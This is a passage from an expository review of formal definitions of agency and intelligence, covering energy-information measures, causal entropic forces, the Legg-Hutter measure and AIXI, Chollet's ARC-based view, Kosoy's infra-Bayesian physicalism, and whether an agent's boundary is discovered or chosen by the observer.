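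This result connects prediction to physics without referring to goals, but it can't serve as a definition of agency. A system with no memory wastes no energy on useless memory, so a rock that stores no information about its surroundings is perfectly efficient by this measure. Still and colleagues also assume that the system has no effect on the signal. This excludes ordinary agents, which change their environment and then respond to those changes.

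The energy loss is also tiny on the scale of an animal. Even for kinesin, a molecular machine that carries cargo inside cells, one molecule of fuel releases about 20 $k_BT$, more than 100 times the loss in the middle row of the table. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a system that needs one bit of information to find a hamburger containing a million joules. Acquiring that bit could in principle take as little as $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, a minute fraction of the energy in the hamburger. Energy efficiency may therefore be a better explanation for prediction in molecules than in people.

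### Intelligence as work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a preprint, turns the relation between energy and information into a definition of intelligence. The central quantity is

$$\chi=\frac{W}{I_{\text{irr}}},$$

where $W$ is the work that the system causes in its environment and $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the information it processes irreversibly, in nats. Processing is irreversible when it merges states that were previously distinct, as erasing a bit does. To calculate $W$, Fagan compares what happens with what would have happened if the system's boundary had been passive. The system therefore gets no credit for an avalanche that was already under way.

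A system does get credit for an avalanche that it sets off. A switch that erases one bit and releases 1,000 joules has an intelligence of about 1,440 joules per nat. A controller that erases 1,000 bits to work out when best to release the same energy scores only 1.4 joules per nat. Fagan also defines a version that counts only the work that serves a particular goal, and the controller could score higher on it if the timing matters. But the goal is "externally specified", so this version doesn't explain what makes a goal the system's own.

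Fagan derives an agent's boundary by optimisation. The best description of an agent is the choice of boundary and internal states that makes the system as efficient as possible. The boundary variables must carry all of the environment's influence on the inside, much as a Markov blanket does. The description must also keep the distinctions the system needs for its work and leave out those that only add processing. Fagan requires the chosen description to maximise both $\chi$ and the work per nat of information that the system preserves, but a boundary that raises one ratio could lower the other. If the observer uses the goal-directed version, the boundary may change with the goal.

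Fagan derives known results from the framework to support the claim that it applies to any physical system. In the double-slit experiment, particles pass through two slits and form an interference pattern, which disappears if a detector records which slit each particle used. Fagan derives the Lindblad equation, a standard equation for this loss of interference. Fagan also derives Einstein's equations for gravity, assuming that gravity arises from limits on information. These derivations test whether the framework is compatible with existing physics, but they don't test whether $\chi$ gives sensible scores to animals or machines.

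The derivation for the two slits is weak even as a test of compatibility. Fagan assumes that the environment keeps no memory of the interaction, and a known theorem then requires a Lindblad-type equation. Fagan chooses the energy-loss term to match that equation. The framework's own contribution is a relation between the rate at which interference disappears and the power the detector uses, but the derivation doesn't determine the value of a constant in that relation.

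### Keeping options open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a more direct link between physics and intelligent behaviour, which they called causal entropic forces. Such a force pushes a system toward states from which it could follow a greater variety of future paths:

$$F(x)=T_c\,\nabla_x S_c(x,\tau).$$

Here $S_c(x,\tau)$ is the entropy of the paths the system might follow from state $x$ over the next $\tau$ units of time, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. This entropy resembles empowerment, but it measures the range of possible paths rather than the range of outcomes the system's actions can control.

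On a large grid, for example, a mouse in the open can make two moves in 16 ways, while a mouse in a corner can make them in only six. If all the paths are equally likely, their entropy is 4 bits in the open and 2.58 bits in the corner, so the force pushes the mouse away from the corner. In simulations by Wissner-Gross and Freer, such a force moved a particle to the middle of a box, made a cart balance a pole, and made simple discs behave in ways that resembled tool use and cooperation.

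Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found a problem with the mathematics. If time passes in steps and the random disturbances are the same everywhere, the paths from every state have the same entropy and the force is zero. In the grid example, the mouse has fewer paths in the corner only because the walls block some of its moves, and on an endless floor every square would have 16 paths. In continuous time, the entropy also depends on a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify. Kappen accepts that a suitable choice of process might produce the forces they reported. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called their claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

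It is also unclear whether the force is physical. A real cart doesn't balance a pole unless something controls it, and in the simulations a program calculates the possible futures and applies the push. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which uses the idea to model groups, interprets it as a principle about what an observer knows. If we are as uncertain as possible about which future path an animal will take, we should expect it to make the choices that lead to more of those paths. On this interpretation, the principle is a way to predict behaviour rather than a force that causes it.

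Keeping options open is often useful, but it differs from pursuing a goal. A mouse driven only by a force that favors keeping its options open would tend to stay out of a dead end, even if the cheese was there.

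## Intelligence as success across many environments

Most of the definitions so far concern whether a system pursues anything, rather than how well it does so. Several researchers have addressed the second question by defining intelligence as success in many different situations. Under this definition, a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else isn't very intelligent.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Most of these describe someone who achieves a goal in surroundings they don't fully know. From this, Legg and Hutter took the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula.

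### The Legg-Hutter measure

The formula assumes someone has already separated the system from its environment. At each step, the system takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards give the system a goal without requiring it to understand language, as treats do for a dog. The environment determines what earns a reward, so each environment defines its own goal. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is the expected total reward.

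Which of two policies earns more reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one policy gets 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but beyond 640 rounds the explorer has the higher total. To avoid choosing a time limit, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

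They include every such environment that a computer program can simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight, and simple ones count for more. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity. Each additional bit halves the weight, which makes the universal intelligence of a policy

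$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the system earns a reward whenever it pulls a particular one of two levers. In the second, it earns a reward whenever it switches levers. The third is chess. If the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 6 bits long (real ones would be far longer), the environments' weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The last column of the table gives the scores on a different reference machine, where the shortest program for chess is 2 bits long and the one for the first environment is 6 bits long.

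| Policy | Fixed lever | Switching levers | Chess | Score | Score on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Chess program | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Learner that remembers which lever paid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Learner that also remembers its last move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On the first machine, perfect chess adds only 0.016 to the chess program's score, and both learners score higher than the program. Legg and Hutter rank similar policies in the same order. They are less sure about humans. Human brains specialise in information from human senses, and humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

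They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue with 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ gives the same four numbers followed by 58.

The weights are also meant to reward good judgement rather than luck. In one example, a questioner gives a player a $10 note each time the player says "yes" and nothing when the player says "no". By the thirteenth round, an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but this time the questioner responds by shooting them. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Over many environments, though, the player who notices patterns does better.

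*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is doubtful because nothing guarantees that the environments a system will meet are the ones that short programs can describe.

The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, an ideal that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives every computable environment $\mu$ a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the exact score of other policies, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for an environment. An examiner could estimate the score by testing a system on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on this kind of estimate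 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, worked toward a test that an examiner could stop at any time.

### The choice of reference machine

In the table, swapping two program lengths moves the chess program from third place to first. Such a swap does little harm to a system that only predicts. A program for one machine can run on any other through a fixed-length translator, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits. A predictor that starts with the wrong weights makes a limited number of extra errors before the evidence corrects them.

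Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a system that acts has no such protection, because its choices affect which evidence it sees. Their proof uses a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any policy that a computer can run, such as always pressing the left lever. This prior gives a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the system follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. The usual mixture gets the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

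While the system follows the policy, both possibilities predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift the weights. A departure can pay only if the punishing environment isn't the real one, so its expected value is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and the favoured policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior also gets only a third right, although tossing a coin would get half.

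Such a prior corresponds to a permissible choice of reference machine, so an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum when an examiner uses another. The examiner can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure so that AIXI scores almost 0 while some other policy scores almost 1. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". McGregor and colleagues used a similar construction to give every deterministic policy a goal for which it is the only optimal policy. Both constructions use an invented environment that penalizes any departure from the policy.

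Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings can depend on the choice of machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference for highly intelligent systems. This is plausible for the machines people use, but nobody has found a principled way to single them out. One proposal was to weight machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but no consistent set of weights exists.

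Another suggestion is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. This doesn't settle which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude the bad cases. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the length of the program that simulates a dogmatic machine on an ordinary one grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, so a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing could need only a short program. Simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only 7 additional bits if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

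Another option is to restrict the measure to environments where the system can see the full state of the world and recover from every mistake. In these environments, a system that looks far enough ahead eventually acts optimally, even if it starts with a bad prior. But the measure is then no longer universal, and it leaves out situations in which a single mistake is fatal.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

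A policy can get a high Legg-Hutter score without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy that only looks up AIXI's early moves in a precomputed table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI, provided that rewards in the distant future count for little.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore distinguishes skill from intelligence. With unlimited prior knowledge or practice, a system can become skilful at any number of tasks and still be helpless with new ones. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise. In simplified form,

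$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of }\ \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems each start with 100 bits of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same new game. If one needed 100 bits of experience and the other needed 900, the first scores five times as high.

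Fast learners also score higher on the Legg-Hutter measure, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They say the ability to solve a hard problem immediately comes from experience rather than intelligence. But their formula, unlike Chollet's, doesn't lower a system's score for what it knew at the start.

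*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The frozen policy, for example, has stopped learning, so its present efficiency is zero however well it plays. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures learning per unit of dissipated work, but counts what a system has already learned as a separate quantity, so it doesn't classify the frozen policy as unintelligent. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adapts the definition to living things by multiplying efficiency by viability, so an organism scores lower for learning a skill if doing so reduces its chances of survival.

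### The ARC tests

Chollet argues that tests of general AI should compare machines with humans and rely on similar prior knowledge in both. The ARC tests apply this principle. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to be easy for humans but hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

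A score on any such test also depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose an AI model solves 60 per cent of the puzzles alone, and 90 per cent when engineers connect it to a program that keeps notes on what it has already tried. The score is 90 per cent if the note-keeping program counts as part of the test-taker, and 60 per cent if it counts as outside help. Hardware can matter in the same way. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a measure in which a program runs on a particular machine, and a default action is used if the program doesn't choose one in time. On such a measure, the same program could score higher on a faster computer.

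Under Chollet's definition, one could count whatever engineers built into the note-keeping program as prior knowledge and include it in the denominator. The percentage of puzzles solved doesn't adjust for the program or for what the model learned in training, so it is evidence of skill at unfamiliar tasks but doesn't measure how efficiently the model acquired that skill.

### Intelligence relative to a goal

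Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, measure intelligence relative to a particular utility function. They compare a system's policy with policies drawn at random and ask how many do at least as well. If $U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$, given some prior beliefs about the world, its intelligence is

$$g_U(\pi)=-\log_2\Pr\big[U(\pi')\ge U(\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random from a chosen baseline distribution.

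Suppose a mouse lives in a maze with ten junctions and can turn left or right at each. It has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible policies. The cheese lies at the end of a route with eight junctions, so the turns at the other two make no difference and four policies reach it. If all policies are equally likely, a mouse that reaches the cheese scores

$$-\log_2\frac{4}{1024}=8\text{ bits}.$$

On this measure, a mouse that misses the cheese scores zero, because every policy does at least as well. By contrast, the MEG measure of MacDermott and colleagues gave the same score to a mouse that always fled the cheese as to one that always reached it. Every policy scores zero when the utility function is constant, so a rock gets no credit for a goal that every policy achieves. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because only the ranking of the policies matters.

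### Inferring which goal a program has

When the goal is unknown, an observer can compare candidate utility functions. Choosing the one with the highest score would be a mistake, because the mouse scores 10 bits for the contrived goal of making exactly the ten turns it makes. Kosoy's solution is to charge each utility function for the length of its shortest description, $K(U)$. The plausibility of a goal is then proportional to

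$$2^{\,g_U(\pi)-K(U)}.$$

Say that describing the cheese goal takes 3 bits, while listing all ten turns takes 12.

| Possible goal of the mouse | Intelligence (bits) | Description (bits) | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | 8 | 3 | 5 | 97.7% |
| Make exactly these ten turns | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.8% |
| None: every outcome is equally good | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.5% |

A simple policy could still look intelligent. A mouse that always turns left scores 10 bits for the goal of always turning left, and that goal might take only 3 bits to describe, which leaves 7 bits after subtracting the description length. To fix this, Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline in which simple policies are more likely. If the baseline gives "always turn left" a probability of 1/8, the mouse scores 3 bits, and subtracting the description length leaves zero. For the same reason, a rock doesn't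 look intelligent just because it always does the same thing.

An earlier version of Kosoy's definition directly addresses the problem of the reference machine. Under this version, any policy that does at least as well as the system's own must require a program at least $g$ bits longer than the combined descriptions of the goal and the prior beliefs. A dogmatic prior doesn't raise the score $g$, because it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy it protects. Changing the reference machine shifts the score by no more than a constant number of bits. That hardly matters if two systems differ by thousands of bits, but it could reverse the order of two systems that score 5 and 8.

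Kosoy counts computing time and memory as well as length, because finding a good policy can take far more work than recognising a good outcome. This answers the objection that a short program that takes a goal and searches for the best policy would close the gap between the two lengths, as it did in the comparison of devices and agents by Orseau and colleagues. The objection also fails when computation is unlimited, because no program can work out the best policy for a prior that covers every computable environment.

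Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a nearly unique goal. This would limit the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, at least for highly intelligent systems. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was false, but hoped that another version would hold.

### An agent without a line around it

The measures described so far require a boundary between the system and the world, with actions going out and observations coming in. Kosoy and Appel object that the laws of physics contain no such boundary. An agent that describes the world from its own point of view also needs "bridge rules", which translate physical states into what it sees and its decisions into physical events. These rules may take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

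They also lead to strange beliefs. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel turns black. This event is simple to describe in terms of pixels, so the robot would have to take seriously the hypothesis that physics changes whenever it happens, even though a towel on a camera is nothing special in physical terms.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to avoid drawing a boundary between agent and environment by treating an agent as a program that the universe may or may not be running. An infra-Bayesian may represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, instead of the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian uses, and plans for the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel consider this necessary because an agent inside the universe is smaller than the universe and can't contain a complete description of it.

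A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe counts as running a program if its physical state depends on the program's output.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two outputs give to any physical event, which here is 0.7. If the observer has no idea which output the program gives, then

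$$\Pr[\text{the program is not running}]\le 1-d=0.3.$$

If the lamp were equally likely to be on in either case, $d$ would be 0 and the universe might not be running the program at all. The transform gives only this upper limit, because examining the universe in more detail could always reveal more programs.

An agent is then located wherever the universe runs its program, and its experiences are the histories on which the program runs. The observer doesn't have to draw a boundary in space, and an agent can have several copies. But the observer still has to supply the program, the possible actions and observations, and a rule for which experiences are consistent with which outputs. This is feasible for software, but nobody knows the program of a mouse, and deciding which physical processes count as part of that program would raise the boundary question again.

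*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of this research, describes a possible application to AI safety called Physicalist Superimitation. An AI would look for agents that could have prevented its creation, identify its user among them, infer the user's utility function and act on it.

The theory makes this harder by requiring that an outcome never get worse because the universe runs more programs, if their outputs stay the same. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never be bad. More generally, no world can be worse than the destruction of everything the agent cares about. People can imagine worlds they consider worse than nothing, so the theory can't represent their preferences as they describe them.

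Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the theory may contain a mistake, or that people who seem to prefer death may not fully believe in it. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to it. Kosoy and Appel proved basic properties of the bridge transform for finite cases, but not that a physicalist agent would learn well. They have since proved results about learning with sets of probability distributions, though not about physicalist agents in particular.

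### What each measure must be given

The three approaches leave different choices to the observer and can give different answers about the same system. The table uses a frozen chess program as an example.

| Measure | What the observer must supply | Score of the chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | A prior over environments, set by the reference machine | Low, unless chess is simple on that machine |
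| Chollet | A set of tasks, and a way to measure prior knowledge and experience | Zero now that it has stopped learning |
| Kosoy and Appel | A utility function, prior beliefs and a baseline of policies | High for winning at chess |

A set of tasks is easier to inspect and criticise than a reference machine or a utility function. People can look at the ARC puzzles and argue that they are too narrow, but it is almost impossible to see the effect of a reference machine on infinitely many environments. A utility function is also explicit, but it gives a system a separate score for each goal. To say which of two systems is more intelligent overall, an observer needs a prior over goals, which sets how much each goal counts.

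## Is the boundary found in the world or chosen by the observer?

Every measure so far requires an observer to supply something, such as a boundary, a set of variables or a list of goals. Sometimes this is only because the observer lacks information. The harder disagreement is about cases where no information is missing. Suppose three people know every physical fact about a heated house, including how it would respond to any intervention. One says that the agent is the thermostat, another that it is the thermostat together with the heater, and the third that the house contains no agent. The boundary is there to be found if at most one of them can be right, whereas an observer has to choose it if all three can be right.

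### Four arguments for choice

Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. To set this frame, an observer has to commit to a boundary, a way of deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a view of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Each commitment corresponds to one of their four conditions for agency.

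The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can be part of the individual that acts and observes, or just an object in the hand. Engineers can likewise choose to draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers.

On the source of action, they compare a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The bird seems to be the source of its movement and the wall doesn't. Kenton and colleagues have a causal test that could make this distinction precise, but they acknowledge that its result depends on the variables in the model.

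The argument about norms relies on the familiar problem that every behaviour fits some goal. For example, one could say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock, and an observer needs some further principle to rule this goal out.

The argument about adaptation is over what counts as a change. For example, a policy might go left or right, whichever way the cheese smells stronger. It adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

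Abel and colleagues describe these arguments as purely philosophical, and they offer no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof that agency depends on one. The conclusion also goes further than the arguments support, because a measurement can require a frame and still give the same result in every frame. The claims about causal variables and adaptation apply to some or many systems, but not all. A system that failed one of the four conditions in every frame would not be an agent in any frame.

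The argument about adaptation is also partly about words. People who say the policy responds to smells and people who say its rule is fixed can agree on both facts. They differ only about which fact "adaptive" should describe.

### What changes when the line moves

Reinforcement learning programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. Engineers can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the optimal values, meaning the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from each situation, depend on this choice.

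In the smallest example, two situations are equally common, and the only action earns a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The learner can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If the step that loses the distinction is part of the agent, the correct values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is always wrong by 0.5. If that step is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. The learner earns 0.5 on average either way, but a standard theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.5 with the second boundary and only −0.5 with the first.

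The best policy can change too. In a variation on another of Jiang's examples, a mouse chooses between two corridors, each leading to a room with a left and a right door. The cheese is behind the left door 90 per cent of the time in the first room and 50 per cent of the time in the second. The mouse's nose detects which door the cheese is behind, but a faulty nerve keeps the signal from reaching its brain.

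| Boundary | The nerve belongs to | Best policy | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the brain | The environment | First corridor, then left door | 0.9 |
| At the nose | The agent | Either corridor, then follow the smell | 1 |

A mouse that always takes the first corridor and the left door is therefore behaving optimally if the boundary is at the brain, but not if it is at the nose. Under Biehl and Virgo's test, which requires optimal behaviour and correctly updated beliefs, the mouse would count as a cheese-seeker only with the boundary at the brain. Jiang points out that this matters for programs that learn by imitation. An expert who can smell the cheese has no reason to prefer the first corridor, so watching the expert won't teach the mouse to take it.

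The mouse does the same thing wherever an observer draws the boundary. Jiang points out that the expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, since anyone can measure it by running the policy many times and averaging the results. Many learning algorithms also behave the same wherever the boundary is drawn, because they use only the network's outputs on the data, which don't change. But the boundary does change the standard of comparison, since it determines which other policies were available.

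Some of this dependence is a defect in the theory. Jiang replaced the usual assumptions about each situation with assumptions about averages over the data, and the learner in the smallest example then had the same guarantee, 0.5, with either boundary.

### Dividing the world into choices and circumstances

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a precise way to write down such divisions. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of choices for the agent, a set $E$ of possible circumstances, and a function that gives the resulting world for each combination:

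$$\cdot : A\times E\to W.$$

It can be written as a table with a row for each choice and a column for each circumstance. This is the frame for someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant's earlier post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines control and observation from the table alone. An agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. The walker therefore controls whether they have an umbrella but not whether it rains. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches one of them when the fact is true and the other when it is false. The walker can't observe the rain, because the table has no row for "carry an umbrella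 only if it rains". Adding that row and its opposite, "carry an umbrella only if it's sunny", would let the walker observe it.

The same four worlds can be divided in other ways:

| Who chooses | Rows | Columns | The agent controls | The agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walker | 2 | 2 | The umbrella | Nothing |
| The weather | 2 | 2 | The rain | Nothing |
| The two together | 4 | 1 | Everything | Nothing |
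| A bystander | 1 | 4 | Nothing | Everything |

The bystander observes everything only trivially, because an agent with one option automatically follows every conditional plan. However the world is divided into agent and environment, no agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as the table has at least one column. If the walker could both observe and control whether they had an umbrella, they could follow the plan "have an umbrella if and only if I don't have one", which is contradictory.

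Exact rules connect some of these tables. Suppose an observer records only whether the walker gets wet, and $p$ translates each detailed world into "wet" or "dry". Replacing every entry $a\cdot e$ with $p(a\cdot e)$ gives the new table. The umbrella row becomes "dry, dry" and the other row becomes "wet, dry". The walker can now guarantee staying dry but can't guarantee getting wet, so they don't control whether they get wet. An observer who knows the detailed table can work this out without further judgement. Garrabrant and colleagues also treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only by duplicate rows or columns, such as separate rows for two umbrellas that lead to the same worlds.

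These rules show how an agent's options change with the description, but they don't show that anything is an agent. The theory assumes that whatever is in the rows can choose freely. Someone could list the possible sizes of a rock as its choices, and the mathematics would still work. Cartesian frames are therefore a good way to express the view that observers choose the boundary, but they don't give a reason to accept it.

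### Looking for agency inside the system

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of a system. They propose a test of how a system processes information. If $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the output and $\mathcal{T}_t$ the rule that turns one into the other, a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule:

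$$R_t=\mathcal{T}_t[I_t]+\text{noise},\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t).$$

They simulated a device for each of three levels and plotted its output against an oscillating input. One of the devices was a memristor, a circuit element whose resistance depends on past voltage.

| Level | How the system responds | Simulated device | Shape of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | To the present input only | Thermostatic switch | Two fixed lines |
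| II | To present and past inputs, by a fixed rule | Memristor | A loop that repeats |
| III | By a rule that its own activity changes | Memristor that adjusts the strength and baseline of its input | A loop that drifts |

Kagan and colleagues claim only that reaching level III is necessary for agency. The plots clearly distinguish the three devices, but each device's level still depends on how an observer describes it. The strength and baseline of the adaptive memristor's input follow their own fixed equations. If an observer counts these two quantities as part of the device's internal state, its overall rule never changes and it belongs to level II, like the ordinary memristor. Abel and colleagues describe this same freedom in their argument about adaptation.

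The treatment of thermostats shows how easily this happens. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in level I and "bang-bang" thermostats in level II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. Their simulated thermostat switches on and off according to an external timetable, so the simulation doesn't test a device that responds to a room's temperature.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, look inside the system for the boundary between levels. They object that an observer can predict behaviour by attributing goals to a system without learning what mechanism starts an action. In their model, the body and the environment form a single lower level, which changes continuously. The agent is a separate set of rules at a higher level, which changes in discrete steps.

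The higher level selects an equation, and the lower level adjusts itself until the equation holds. Suppose the lower level contains two functions, $X$ and $Y$, and $Y$ multiplies its input by 3. If the selected equation is $X=Y$, feedback adjusts the lower level until $X$ also multiplies by 3. If the higher level then switches to $X=Y\circ Y$, which means applying $Y$ twice, $X$ moves toward multiplying by 9. The movement starts because the equation has changed, although nothing in the environment has. In simplified form, with $x$ for the lower level and $c$ for the selected equation, the two sets of rules are

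$$x_{t+1}=p\big(x_t,\ \text{error in the equation } c_t\big),\qquad c_{T+1}=P(c_T).$$

Ohmura and colleagues identify the rule $P$ with the "I" that starts an action. They prove that a higher level fully determined by the lower level would have no influence of its own, because one could replace every mention of it with the lower-level quantities that determine it. Their model avoids this because the lower-level variables $x$ don't determine the selected equation.

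But any real system would have to store the equation somewhere. If an observer includes that physical memory among the lower-level variables, a single set of rules describes the whole system and the separate higher level disappears. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish the levels by whether they change discretely or continuously. Yet a heating timer that switches between "keep the bedroom as warm as the kitchen" and "keep the bedroom as warm as the hall" seems to have the same two levels. They also assume the distinction between system and environment, since without it they couldn't say that an action starts inside the system. They acknowledge that it is unclear how an experimenter could intervene on the discrete states of a real brain.

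An agent's boundary is more likely to be discoverable if the agent is alive. *A Matter of Time* bases autonomy on whether a system regenerates the constraints that keep it going. On that approach, a person's skin belongs to the person in a way that Bohr's stick doesn't, because the body keeps rebuilding its skin but not the stick. Any observer could check this physical difference. The approach helps much less with a thermostat or a chess program, because neither rebuilds any of its parts.

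### Relative need not mean arbitrary

Speed depends on the frame of reference but is still objective, so Kagan and colleagues are too quick to conclude that a frame-dependent property can't be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour through a train moving at 100, the passenger's speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Observers in either frame can convert one figure into the other, and they agree about whether the passenger reaches the dining car.

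For agency to depend on a frame the way speed does, there must be similar rules for converting between frames. Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive power as one possibility. If any such principle is defensible, the commitments aren't entirely arbitrary.

Some accounts separate what the observer chooses from what follows from that choice. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) describes an observer who decides which states of a system count as good. Another observer might choose differently and attribute other norms and beliefs to the same system, but both can test how the system moves between its states, which is a physical fact. Tsiokos likewise measures agency relative to two choices, the time horizon and what counts as outside, and compares systems only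 when both match.

The best evidence that the observer chooses the boundary comes from the actor-critic programs, which have two agents in one correct model and one in another. Two people who know all the facts can therefore count the agents differently and both be right, and the abstraction rule of Jørgensen and colleagues connects their answers. This doesn't show that both could be right if they disagreed about whether there is any agent at all.

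If the answer to whether a system is an agent were the same in every admissible frame, it would be as good as a discovery about the world. But it is hard to say which frames are admissible. A mouse that learns where the cheese is adapts whether an observer draws the boundary around its brain or its whole body, but not in a description that lists only particles and their unchanging laws. Excluding that description just because it contains no agents would assume the answer. There would have to be an independent reason to exclude it, such as that no one could use it to predict what the mouse will do next.

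The alternative is to justify a rule for choosing one frame. Beck and Ramstead prefer the division that gives the simplest good description, and Fagan prefers the boundary that makes the system most efficient. Each rule gives a definite answer once an observer accepts it, but picking out the things people already call agents is not enough to justify it. If rules based on prediction, simplicity and efficiency picked out the same boundaries in many different systems, that would be good evidence that the boundaries exist in the world. If the rules kept picking out different boundaries, even with all the facts available, observers would have to say which purpose their boundary serves.

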